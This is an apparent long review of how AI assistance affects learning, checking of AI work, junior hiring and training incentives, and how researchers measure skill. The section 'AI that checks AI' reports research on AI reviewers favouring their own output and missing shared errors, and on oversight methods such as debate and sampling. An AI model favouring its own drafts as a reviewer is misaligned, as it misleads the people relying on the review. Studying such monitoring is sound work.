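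In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Anthropic illustrates how domain knowledge can help with the example of an accountant who has never used Python and could not have written a script to reconcile accounts, but who knows which rules it must follow and catches the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. The example supports the premise that catching errors takes domain skill, but it also shows that checking something can take a different skill from producing it.

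### When checking is easier than producing

The obvious objection to the argument is that checking work is often easier than doing it. To find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, a person might have to try 24 primes. To check that the answer is 89 and 97, they only need to multiply them, which a twelve-year-old can do without knowing any method for finding them.

Some mathematical proofs are similar. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean can then check that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. People who could never have found the proof, or even followed it, can trust that the theorem is true, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

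A proof checker doesn't check that a formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, someone might mistakenly write a theorem about all numbers that are greater than 10 and less than 5. The checker would accept a proof of any claim about these numbers, however absurd, because no such number exists to be a counterexample. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the definitions and the statement, although this is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

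Ordinary software is harder to check because tests find only the problems they were written to find. Suppose an AI writes a program to split a $100 bill between three people, along with a test that each share is $33.33. The program passes, but the shares add up to $99.99. An accountant would notice the missing cent, but a programmer might not.

| Output | What can check it | What a person still has to judge |
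|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a number | One multiplication | Almost nothing |
| A formal proof | A proof-checking program | Whether the statement says what they meant |
| A computer program | Tests | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| A patent claim | A dispute, perhaps years later | Whether a competitor could get around it |
| The design of a large software system | Years of use | Whether it will cope as needs change |

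No program can confirm that a legal draft or a system design is good. Checking can take as long as doing the work, or longer. Some of Anthropic's engineers spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to understand and clean up code they hadn't written. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

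Bainbridge suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. A firm could apply this to an AI tool, for example by having it make ten small changes to a program, each with a reason, instead of one large change. That would make checking easier, but the reviewer would still have to be able to judge whether the reasons were good.

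Many of Anthropic's engineers delegate mainly what they can easily check. One praised Claude for work where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". This approach is sensible for people who know the work, but novices may misjudge which tasks are easy to check. Someone who has never drafted a patent may think a fluent draft is easy to check because nothing in it seems wrong.

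So the objection holds for work with a reliable checker, where people can delegate with little risk that errors will get through, but it barely weakens the argument in fields such as law and software design.

### Knowing that a proof is correct and understanding it

Even in mathematics, some people think a correct answer isn't enough. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that AI companies treat solutions as the goal, when mathematicians have valued them mainly as a sign of better understanding.

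Before AI, someone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists say they often choose problems for students mainly to develop the students' skills. When an AI system produces the solution directly, mathematicians can get the result without gaining new understanding or training a student. In Fan's notation, the proof is Y, and what the mathematician can do afterwards is K.

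STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each paper to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. The video gives some evidence that an author understands a theorem, whereas a proof checker can only show that the theorem is true. This evidence is limited, since an author could read out an explanation that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for.

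In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He thinks interpreting what an AI system produces may take many people, as interpreting some human work already does.

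As Nguyen notes, mathematicians rely on results that no single person fully understands. But people wrote the parts of that classification, so someone presumably understood each part at the time. An AI system can produce a correct proof before anyone understands any of it, and people then have to choose to do the work of understanding it. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding", and on that view a correct proof is unfinished if nobody studies it.

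This disagreement is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't show that people will miss errors. An engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use a checked proof and ignore the dispute. The dispute still matters indirectly for supervision, because people need to understand a subject to tell whether a formal statement captures the right question.

### AI that checks AI

If people are bad at watching for rare errors, another AI system could do it instead. It wouldn't get bored after half an hour and could read every document. This will probably reduce how much checking people do.

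But AI reviewers have biases, including self-preference, a tendency to favour their own output. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. The bias would do most harm where the model's work is worse than a person's, because a firm that lets the model choose between its own draft and an employee's could throw away the better one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own tasks, and none met the standard for an employee.

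A model that rates its own work too highly might still find errors in it, such as a bug in its code, when someone asks it to look for them. The more general problem is that an AI reviewer may share the writer's misunderstandings.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system writes 1,000 documents, and 100 contain a serious error. A reviewer that catches 90% of the errors would miss 10. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, it may miss all 50 of those and 10% of the rest, for a total of 55. Using another company's model for the review would help if it makes different mistakes, but adding a third model with the same misunderstanding would not.

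Someone also has to check how well the AI reviewer works. Bainbridge raised this problem about alarms in industrial plants. Plants need alarms because people can't watch displays for long, but an alarm can fail without anyone noticing. One answer is to have skilled people check a random sample. If 1% of documents still contain a serious error after the AI review, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 200 has about an 87% chance. A firm could therefore supervise a great deal of work with fewer experts than before, but it would depend heavily on their ability to recognise the errors when they see them.

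Some AI researchers are developing ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them at the task, an aim often called scalable oversight. In one method, called debate, two AI models argue for different answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments, and a person who couldn't have answered alone decides which is right. The researchers hope that a false claim is easier to recognise once an equally capable opponent has attacked it.

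*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The debating models could read the stories and quote from them. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. Debate also raised the accuracy of weaker AI models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

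The result is encouraging, but the judges lacked information rather than skill. Anyone who can read can see that a quotation from a story supports one answer, but a person who doesn't know patent law might hear two good arguments about a claim and still be unable to choose between them. Methods like debate are designed for a judge who knows less than the system, and it's unclear how little the judge can know before these methods stop working. Shen and Tamkin point out that supervising more capable AI will be harder if people's own skills weaken at the same time.

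### Whether supervision can be taught directly

The last premise is that people learn to check work largely by doing that work themselves. Much of the evidence supports this, but people can also learn from good examples, as they did with cover letters. If checking work is partly a separate skill from producing it, employers might be able to teach it without having juniors spend years doing work that an AI can do.

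Some of the training that Bainbridge describes for plant operators works this way. Simple pictures of a control panel are enough to teach people to recognise certain faults. For faults that develop over time, trainees need a simulator that shows the plant changing. A simulator also lets them practise on rare events that the trainer knows about and they don't, which they might otherwise meet only once in a career.

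A law firm could do something similar by giving juniors AI drafts with known errors, asking them to find the errors, and then showing them what they missed. Juniors would get the quick feedback that real patent work lacks, and they would see far more mistakes in a month than in ordinary reviewing, particularly as AI tools improve. The firm should keep the planted errors out of real client work, both because some might get through and because, as Bainbridge warns, people stop trusting a system if they see it fail more often than it really does.

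Bainbridge also explains that such training might not be enough, because learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones or teach them how to correct what they find. A junior who has learned to look for "must" and "essential" in patent claims may miss a claim that is too narrow for another reason. To notice that, they probably need a sense of how they would have written the claim, which is hard to get without having written claims themselves.

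The senior patent lawyers who had used Google's tool for three months did better than others at correcting a flawed draft, while juniors showed no average gain. This fits the idea that people need experience doing the work before reviewing teaches them much, but there were too few juniors to be confident. Good experiments that compare ways of teaching supervision are hard to find.

A useful experiment would randomly assign new employees to spend six months mainly writing drafts themselves, mainly reviewing AI drafts with feedback, or doing half of each. At the end, everyone would look for errors in AI drafts on unfamiliar topics, including kinds of error the training hadn't covered. If the reviewers did as well as the writers on the unfamiliar errors, that would be strong evidence against the premise that people must do the work to learn to check it. If they did well only on the familiar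 ones, employers would still need juniors to produce some work themselves.

Such training costs the most, relative to its visible benefits, when the AI rarely makes mistakes. Operators who handle alarms all day get plenty of practice on the job. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

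## Who pays for workers to learn

If people must have done the work themselves before they can check it, somebody has to pay for the time they spend learning. A junior who practises is slower than one who delegates to AI, and the benefit of practice comes later, possibly at another firm. An employer can therefore have a sound financial reason to choose speed over skill, even when practice would produce more in total.

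### Work that produces two things

A junior lawyer who reviews a contract also becomes a slightly better lawyer. Economists call the finished review and the added skill joint products, because one activity produces both. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes training at law firms, banks and consultancies this way. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the associate's salary during the training. *Writing Is Not Thinking* (Fourie, 2026) applies the same idea to scholars, whose writing produces a manuscript now and better judgement next year. Fan denotes the work produced by Y and the learning by ΔK.

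A law firm can sell the contract review a lawyer completes, but it benefits from the lawyer's improved skill only if the lawyer stays. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that this gives firms little reason to pay for general training, meaning training in skills that other employers also want. A rival can wait until the training is over and then offer the worker more money. A firm runs much less risk when it teaches people to use its own filing system, because that skill is worth nothing to other employers.

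Firms that train workers risk losing them to other firms. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites a study of a Fortune 500 firm that closed offices and later called people back. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, and other firms were more likely to poach them.

Employers have traditionally recovered the cost of training juniors before they left by giving them routine work that was useful straight away. AI can now do much of that work.

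### A two-period example

The following numbers are invented. A junior can delegate to an AI tool or practise, and in the second period everyone works with AI.

| Output | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior delegates and stays unskilled | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Junior practises and becomes skilled | 11 | 22 | 33 |

Practice lowers the junior's output by 4 in the first period and raises it by 7 in the second. But suppose wages are the same either way, and the firm replaces anyone who leaves with an unskilled worker, who produces 15. If p is the chance that the junior stays, the firm's expected output with practice is 11 + 22p + 15(1 − p) = 26 + 7p. That is more than the 30 it would get without practice only if p is greater than 4/7, or about 57%.

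If half of trained juniors leave, the firm expects 29.5 from practice, which is less than it would get from delegation. The economy would still gain 3 from practice, because the juniors who leave use their skills elsewhere. A manager whose bonus depends on first-period output has even less reason to allow practice, since only the loss of 4 affects the bonus.

The firm could offer the junior a raise to stay, but that would reduce its gain. With a raise of 2, the firm would keep only 5 of the 7, so the chance of the junior staying would have to exceed 80%.

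Flexible wages would solve Becker's problem more neatly. The junior could accept 4 less in the first period and earn it back in the second, when they would be worth 7 more to any employer. But many juniors can't afford this, and banks rarely lend against skills someone hasn't acquired yet. Some work longer hours instead. Ide notes that junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week, and interprets long hours for low effective pay as partly what juniors give in return for working with top practitioners.

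In general, the threshold is the output lost during practice divided by the later advantage of being skilled. As AI improves, the threshold rises or falls depending on whom the improvement helps.

| Invented improvement in AI | Unskilled with AI | Junior practising | Skilled with AI | Chance of staying must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original example) | 15 | 11 | 22 | 57% |
| Helps only unskilled workers | 16 | 11 | 22 | 83% |
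| Helps both equally | 16 | 11 | 23 | 71% |
| Helps skilled workers three times as much | 16 | 11 | 25 | 56% |
| Makes practice more productive | 15 | 13 | 22 | 29% |

An AI tool that helps only unskilled workers raises the threshold because practice then gives up more output and skill adds less. Once unskilled workers produce 16.5, practice and delegation both total 33 and the threshold reaches 100%. Beyond that point, practice produces less in total than delegation, so the firm is right to delegate unless it needs the skill for something else. Even an improvement that helps everyone equally makes firms less willing to train. For the threshold to stay at 57%, skilled workers would have to gain 2.75 times as much as unskilled ones.

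The results also depend heavily on how long the skill is useful. If the second period were three times as long, practice would return 21 instead of 7, and a 19% chance that the worker stays throughout would be enough. The example therefore shows how a firm's interests can differ from the economy's, but not how often they do.

### Apprentices who pay with their labour

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models this bargain. A novice with no cash works for an expert in exchange for training, and can leave at any time with whatever knowledge they have. The novice stays only because there is more to learn. This gives the expert a reason to prolong the training, which may be why apprenticeships often look longer than necessary.

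*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds a technology that does the menial tasks and may also make experts more productive. The outcome depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, the expert has less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI could then make it unprofitable to train anyone.

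Suppose a novice at the threshold produces 10 and a trained expert produces 30, so the ratio is 3. If AI doubles both figures, the ratio stays at 3 and the model still guarantees that training is profitable. If AI raises them to 15 and 36, the ratio falls to 2.4. Training might still be profitable, but the model no longer guarantees it.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) uses a law firm to illustrate the danger. AI lets new associates start on more advanced work and bill more for it, but they also finish their training sooner, so the partners benefit from their underpaid work for less time. The firm may therefore hire fewer associates, even though each one is more useful from the first day.

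### Mentors, tasks and the timing of pay

Ide focuses more on who trains juniors than on how many juniors get jobs. In Ide's model, people work for one period as novices and one as experts. Novices learn by working beside an expert and become exactly as skilled as that expert. They can't borrow, and wages can't go below zero, so they can't pay extra for a place with the best mentors.

When AI takes over some entry-level tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. If the ten best experts each trained ten novices and now need only eight, 20 of the 100 novices have to learn from someone less skilled. Output rises at once, since AI does the tasks better and more experts can operate. But the best methods spread more slowly, so growth can fall even if every novice still has a job. The effect reverses if AI saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more novices in total. Ide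 thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on juniors moving between mentors.

In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), workers learn by doing their work. The more kinds of task firms leave to workers, the faster everyone in the industry learns. Each firm is too small to affect that speed, so none takes it into account when it automates a task. A worker can't solve the problem by accepting lower pay, because one person's pay cut won't change what a firm automates.

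The same technology also helps experienced managers create new tasks. If people can learn a lot at work, the economy can therefore settle into either of two states. In one, firms automate little, and juniors learn quickly and become managers who create more work to learn from. In this state, cheaper AI makes people better off. In the other, firms automate most entry-level work, few people learn, and cheaper AI can push learning to zero. Afrouzi and colleagues call this second state a human-capital trap. Profits are about the same in both states, so firms have little reason to avoid the trap, and workers bear nearly all of the loss.

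The key assumption is that people learn by doing the tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues cite the Trio experiment in support, but such a short experiment is weak evidence about learning over a whole career. People also learned from reading an AI-written cover letter, so they may still learn some of the same skills when AI does the task for them.

In both models, something stops people from making a worthwhile deal. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automation can reduce long-run output even if everyone can borrow and every market works perfectly. This happens because automation moves pay to later in life, which makes careers that need experience less attractive.

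For example, under their wage formulas, if senior work accounts for 60% of output, a worker might earn 40 as a junior and 60 as a senior. If machines can then do the junior work for 38, the junior wage falls to 38 and the senior wage rises to about 62. Total pay barely changes, but for someone who counts later pay at two thirds of its value, the career is now worth 79.4 instead of 80. A few people therefore choose other work, and the economy loses more from their missing expertise than it saves by using machines. A large saving reverses the result. If machines did the junior work for 20, the senior wage would be about 95 and the career would be worth about 83.5.

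Of the researchers behind these models, only Asriyan and colleagues tested theirs against data on automation, although the data are about robots. American industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks had larger falls in employment, an older workforce and a steeper rise in pay with age, as the model predicts. In a version of the model with realistic savings, they estimate that robots still raised total output, but that almost all of the growth in market output disappeared because people left the labour force.

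People can also underinvest in their own skill even when no employer is involved. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a person's skill as rising or falling depending on how much effort they put in. Effort is unpleasant and AI can replace some of it, so people with better AI try less hard and fewer of them become skilled. AI can therefore raise output at every skill level and still lower the average. Suppose half of workers are skilled and produce 20 while the rest produce 10, for an average of 15. If a better tool adds 2 to everyone's output but the skilled share eventually falls to a fifth, the average drops to 14 (0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 12).

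Aouad and colleagues also assume that the AI can make mistakes and that some people handle those mistakes better than others. People who start with an advantage may then keep putting in effort and improve, while others rely on the tool and fall behind. The workforce can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one.

These models show that faster work can reduce later output or growth, but not that this is happening. They also have different implications for policy. If juniors can't afford training, a loan could make both sides better off. In the model with perfect markets, preventing the fall in output would hurt somebody, such as today's senior workers, who get higher wages without having accepted lower wages as juniors.

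### Fewer junior jobs

Hiring is the part of this argument with the most data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The fall came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than losing more of those they had, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

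Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell mainly through slower hiring, while promotions of existing staff rose (as reported in Garicano, 2025, *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*). However, firms that already planned to hire fewer juniors may have been keener to adopt AI.

A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds training, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (cited in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The estimate covers workers of all ages and assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. The gap comes from people firms never hired, not from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

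Interest rates are the main rival explanation. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the payroll pattern is not an early effect of AI. They found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, when rates were rising and ChatGPT had not yet come out, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, adds remote work and overhiring during the pandemic as possible causes. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, blames both AI and a long-term oversupply of graduates, according to BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*.

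The payroll researchers reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that interest rates don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap also widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. So rates could have started the decline and AI could have prolonged it. But the researchers don't claim to have measured the effect of AI, and they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap.

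Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with other groups. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made no difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is counted neither as a programmer nor as unemployed.

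Fewer junior jobs mean fewer chances to learn, but none of these studies tested anyone's skills. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that reduced hiring is reducing the supply of future experts. This is plausible, but it depends on how many of the people firms still hire become experts. A profession that used to hire 100 juniors a year, of whom 50 became senior, could now hire 81 and still produce 50 seniors if 62% of them advanced. The rise in promotions at firms with AI may mean that a larger share of juniors are becoming senior, or that those firms are promoting people sooner, with less experience.

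### Subsidies, contracts and harder work for juniors

Governments can share the cost of training. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training that develops judgement. In the two-period example, a payment of 3 towards the output lost during practice would leave the firm with a cost of 1, so it would gain from training as long as the worker's chance of staying exceeded 14%. But the government would also pay firms that would have trained people anyway, and the money is wasted if the certificate doesn't reflect what trainees can do.

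RAISE US is trying something similar in the United States. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that the organisation has more than $500 million for education and training, and is starting with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It is also exploring changes to corporate taxes that would encourage firms to keep people in work. Its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which have an interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs. It announced its plans only in June 2026, so it's too early to judge the results.

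Afrouzi and colleagues warn against a general tax on AI, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new work. They propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones at the same rate. The scheme would be hard to administer, because a firm may use the same AI subscription for both.

Firms could instead ask juniors to repay their training by working for less afterwards. This would protect the employer, but Kellogg Insight points out that it would be costly for the apprentice. Rival firms could also agree to train people together. If every firm trained its juniors, a firm that lost a skilled worker could hire another, so the fear of losing people would matter much less. But each firm would still save money by letting the others do the training. Universities could help by teaching students enough to be more useful than AI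 on their first day at work, though this would move much of the cost to students and taxpayers.

Finally, a firm can change what juniors do. *The Capability Transfer* argues that once AI handles the easy tasks, only the hardest ones still turn a junior into an expert. The firm would have to let juniors attempt these without AI, hold them responsible for the results, and accept lower quality for a while. Firms may be more willing to keep juniors for such work than for routine tasks. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes a survey in which firms were randomly assigned questions about either standardised entry-level tasks or tasks that need judgement, and concludes that complexity reduces the risk of automation. But the survey asked what firms would probably do, and they may act differently when clients can see a junior's mistakes and a competitor is offering to hire the juniors they have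 just trained.

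## How to measure competence separately from output

A firm that pays for juniors to practise will want to know whether they learned anything. It can't learn this from its ordinary records, which track finished work and not what people can do alone. Researchers have the same problem on a larger scale.

### Usage records and experiments

AI companies can see what millions of people ask for and what the model produces, but they don't test those people later without the tool. Experiments do test people, but those Fan reviewed had roughly a thousand participants at most. Even the larger cover-letter experiment had only 2,238 adults, whereas one of Anthropic's datasets contains four million conversations.

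Usage data and learning experiments also tend to cover different people. Fan compared Anthropic's usage data with the education that 670 American occupations require. Average exposure to AI was 12% to 13% in occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree, and below 1% in those that need little preparation. The usage data therefore mostly describe skilled work, while most experiments on learning test students and beginners. Fan calls this the "stock–formation gap". The data show people using the stock of skills they already have, but provide little evidence of how people form new ones.

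Adding grades to usage records doesn't separate competence from output. Fan tried this with a public dataset of 181 university students' chatbot conversations and grades. The students scored much higher on assignments that allowed AI than in supervised exams, but the gap may also reflect differences in format, timing and how much each counts. Fan concludes that researchers should link people's AI use, with their consent, to tests designed for the purpose. People would take these tests without AI and after a delay, and some problems would be new to them.

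Such a study would have to be large. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, or 400 per group for an effect of 0.2 SD and 1,600 per group for 0.1 SD.

### Why assisted scores predict too much

The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues shows the problem with estimating ability from assisted work. In each puzzle, the 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask a simulated AI for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 or 0.18 points, depending on the group.

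Wu and colleagues used each person's speed in the middle phase, in correct objects per minute, to predict their speed in the last phase. On average, the prediction was too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had asked for help and too low by 0.15 for everyone else. These errors offset each other because a single formula was fitted to everyone. If two people each get four objects right per minute, but the tool revealed one of the first person's four, a formula based only on speed makes the same prediction for both.

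A better approach is to measure ability before the help arrives. But the first score is also a noisy measure, since someone who was unlucky in the first phase will seem to improve later without learning anything. The researchers' statistical model therefore treats accuracy and speed as two imperfect signs of one underlying ability. It estimates each person's ability at the start and the change afterwards:

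ability at the end = ability at the start + change

change = 0.67 − 0.53 × ability at the start + 0.13 × solo share + individual variation

Solo share is the proportion of the middle phase that someone spent working before asking for help. In the model, both solo share and starting ability are relative to the average. People improved more if they started out weaker or worked alone for longer, but the number of requests did not predict improvement once the model accounted for starting ability. One extra minute alone, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end.

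The evidence for solo share is weak, as its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.246. The researchers randomised only the availability and price of help. People chose how long to keep trying, and persistent people may learn more anyway. People with cheaper help made about twice as many requests (6.7 against 3.3) and improved less than people with no help, but both differences pass only a lenient statistical test. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that previously had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had help.

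### Mathematics students before and after ChatGPT

Fan found two platforms that record both practice and skill on a large scale. One hosts programming competitions, where ratings show how skilled competitors are. The other is ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues studied over ten years in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026).

The researchers couldn't see who used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. Students could paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems were much harder to give to a chatbot because students had to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students had become quicker or lazier in general, their time on both kinds should have fallen. If they were using chatbots, it should have fallen mainly on word problems, and only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

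The researchers found the second pattern in 3.2 million records of students working on problems. Eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems had fallen by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It had fallen by 31.3% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, but had not detectably changed in Grade 5, where children have less freedom to use a chatbot.

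To see whether students also knew less, the researchers examined results from a placement test that American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Students usually take it once, practise on the platform and then take it again. Even at the same college, some students are supervised at a testing centre and others take the test remotely without supervision. The software chooses most questions to suit each student, which would distort a comparison over time, so the researchers used only questions that it had assigned at random.

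| Change on word problems relative to graph problems | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | No detectable change | 11.6% less |
| Odds of a correct answer | 25% lower | 85% higher |
| Answers used to estimate the odds | 6,698 | 3,223 |

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students had previously got 60% of word problems right, a 25% fall in the odds would lower that to about 53%, and an 85% rise would raise it to about 74%. A college that looked only at unsupervised tests would have seen a large improvement.

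Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI plausibly explains the whole pattern. Chatbots very likely explain the better unsupervised results, but the worse supervised results could have a separate cause. For example, if recent students read less well, they would struggle more with word problems than with graphs, whether or not they had used AI to study. The study-time records and the test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who hurried were the ones who later did badly.

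The supervised result rests on those 6,698 answers, not the headline 3.2 million, so it is also much less certain than readers might assume. Its interval runs from 44% to 2% lower odds. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. The method may also stop working soon, because newer AI models can read graphs and operate a browser.

### Choices that change the answer

Even in a randomised experiment, the result can depend on when people take the test. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes report that Middlebury students with access to AI were 7.2 percentage points ahead straight after studying and 3.9 points ahead a week later. About half of the lead remained, compared with three quarters in the earlier version. Chance could now explain the remaining lead (p = 0.068).

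They also changed how they classified people's use of AI. In the earlier version, a language model put about a third of the AI users in the group that mainly had the tool do the work, and a week later this group scored 0.19 SD above students without AI. For the new version, a research assistant read every conversation and put only 9% of users in that group, probably six or seven people. This smaller group scored 0.24 SD below the students without AI. Neither figure is precise enough to rely on, but the reversal is a good reason to decide how to classify people before looking at their scores.

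Tests should include problems people haven't seen, unlike the follow-up questions in the Argentine experiment, which were about the same case. Fan describes another experiment, with 117 students, in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they knew or could apply to a new topic.

Results also depend on whether a test requires people to produce work, explain it or find errors in it. In the Trio experiment, the gap was largest on debugging questions, so a quiz only about reading code might have shown very little difference. In one pilot, Shen and Tamkin noticed that people were scrolling through the quiz to find answers in the code included in other questions, so the researchers split it across several pages.

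Secret use of AI may be the hardest problem to detect. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25% in the second pilot, and participants also used AI on the quiz. The researchers then switched to a recruitment service that let them record screens, and used the recordings to check that people followed the rules.

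When people in the comparison group secretly practise with AI, the difference between the groups understates AI's effect. Suppose that practising with AI lowers test scores by 15 points. If 35% of the comparison group secretly does so, that group's average falls by about 5 points, and the researchers see a gap of about 10. If people also cheat on the test, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

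Removing the rule-breakers afterwards would undo much of the benefit of random assignment. It is safer to compare everyone by the group they were assigned to. Contractor and Reyes did this even though only about 70% of the students allowed to use AI used it. They also had two proctors in each room mark rule-breakers on a seating chart.

### Why pooled studies report large learning gains

Some reviews combine tests taken with AI and tests taken without it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming students and found a small average effect on "learning" (0.14), which chance could explain. It then separated the studies by whether students could use AI in the final test.

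| AI in the final test | Studies | Average effect (Hedges' g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed for the AI group | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Not allowed | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

The 0.76 could appear even if nobody had learned anything, since it compares students who had AI during the test with students who didn't. The overall average depends heavily on how many studies of each kind a review includes. With equal weights, it would be 0.35 if half the studies allowed AI in the test and 0.68 if nine in ten did.

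Some well-known reviews report a similar figure. *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance* pooled 19 studies and found an effect of 0.683, and the review of 69 studies that Yan and colleagues criticise found 0.7. These results don't prove that either review had such a mix. But Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, found that studies in this field often use poorly matched comparison groups and tests with no clear link to lasting learning. They conclude that nobody can yet confidently credit ChatGPT with the gains.

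The new version of Contractor and Reyes's pooled analysis covers 14 other randomised studies in which everyone took the test without AI. The average effect was 0.19 SD (interval 0.08 to 0.29), almost the same as before. So it may well be positive for unaided scores, but it is much smaller than 0.7. The 14 studies also cover different subjects and tools from the larger reviews, so removing AI from the test doesn't explain all of the difference.

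### What people think they have learned

Asking people what they have learned is easier than testing them, but their answers may not reflect a real difference. The Middlebury students with access to AI did better on the first test, yet they rated their knowledge no higher than the others did. Students without access guessed that AI would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, while those with access guessed 3.0. The estimated effect was 3.9 points.

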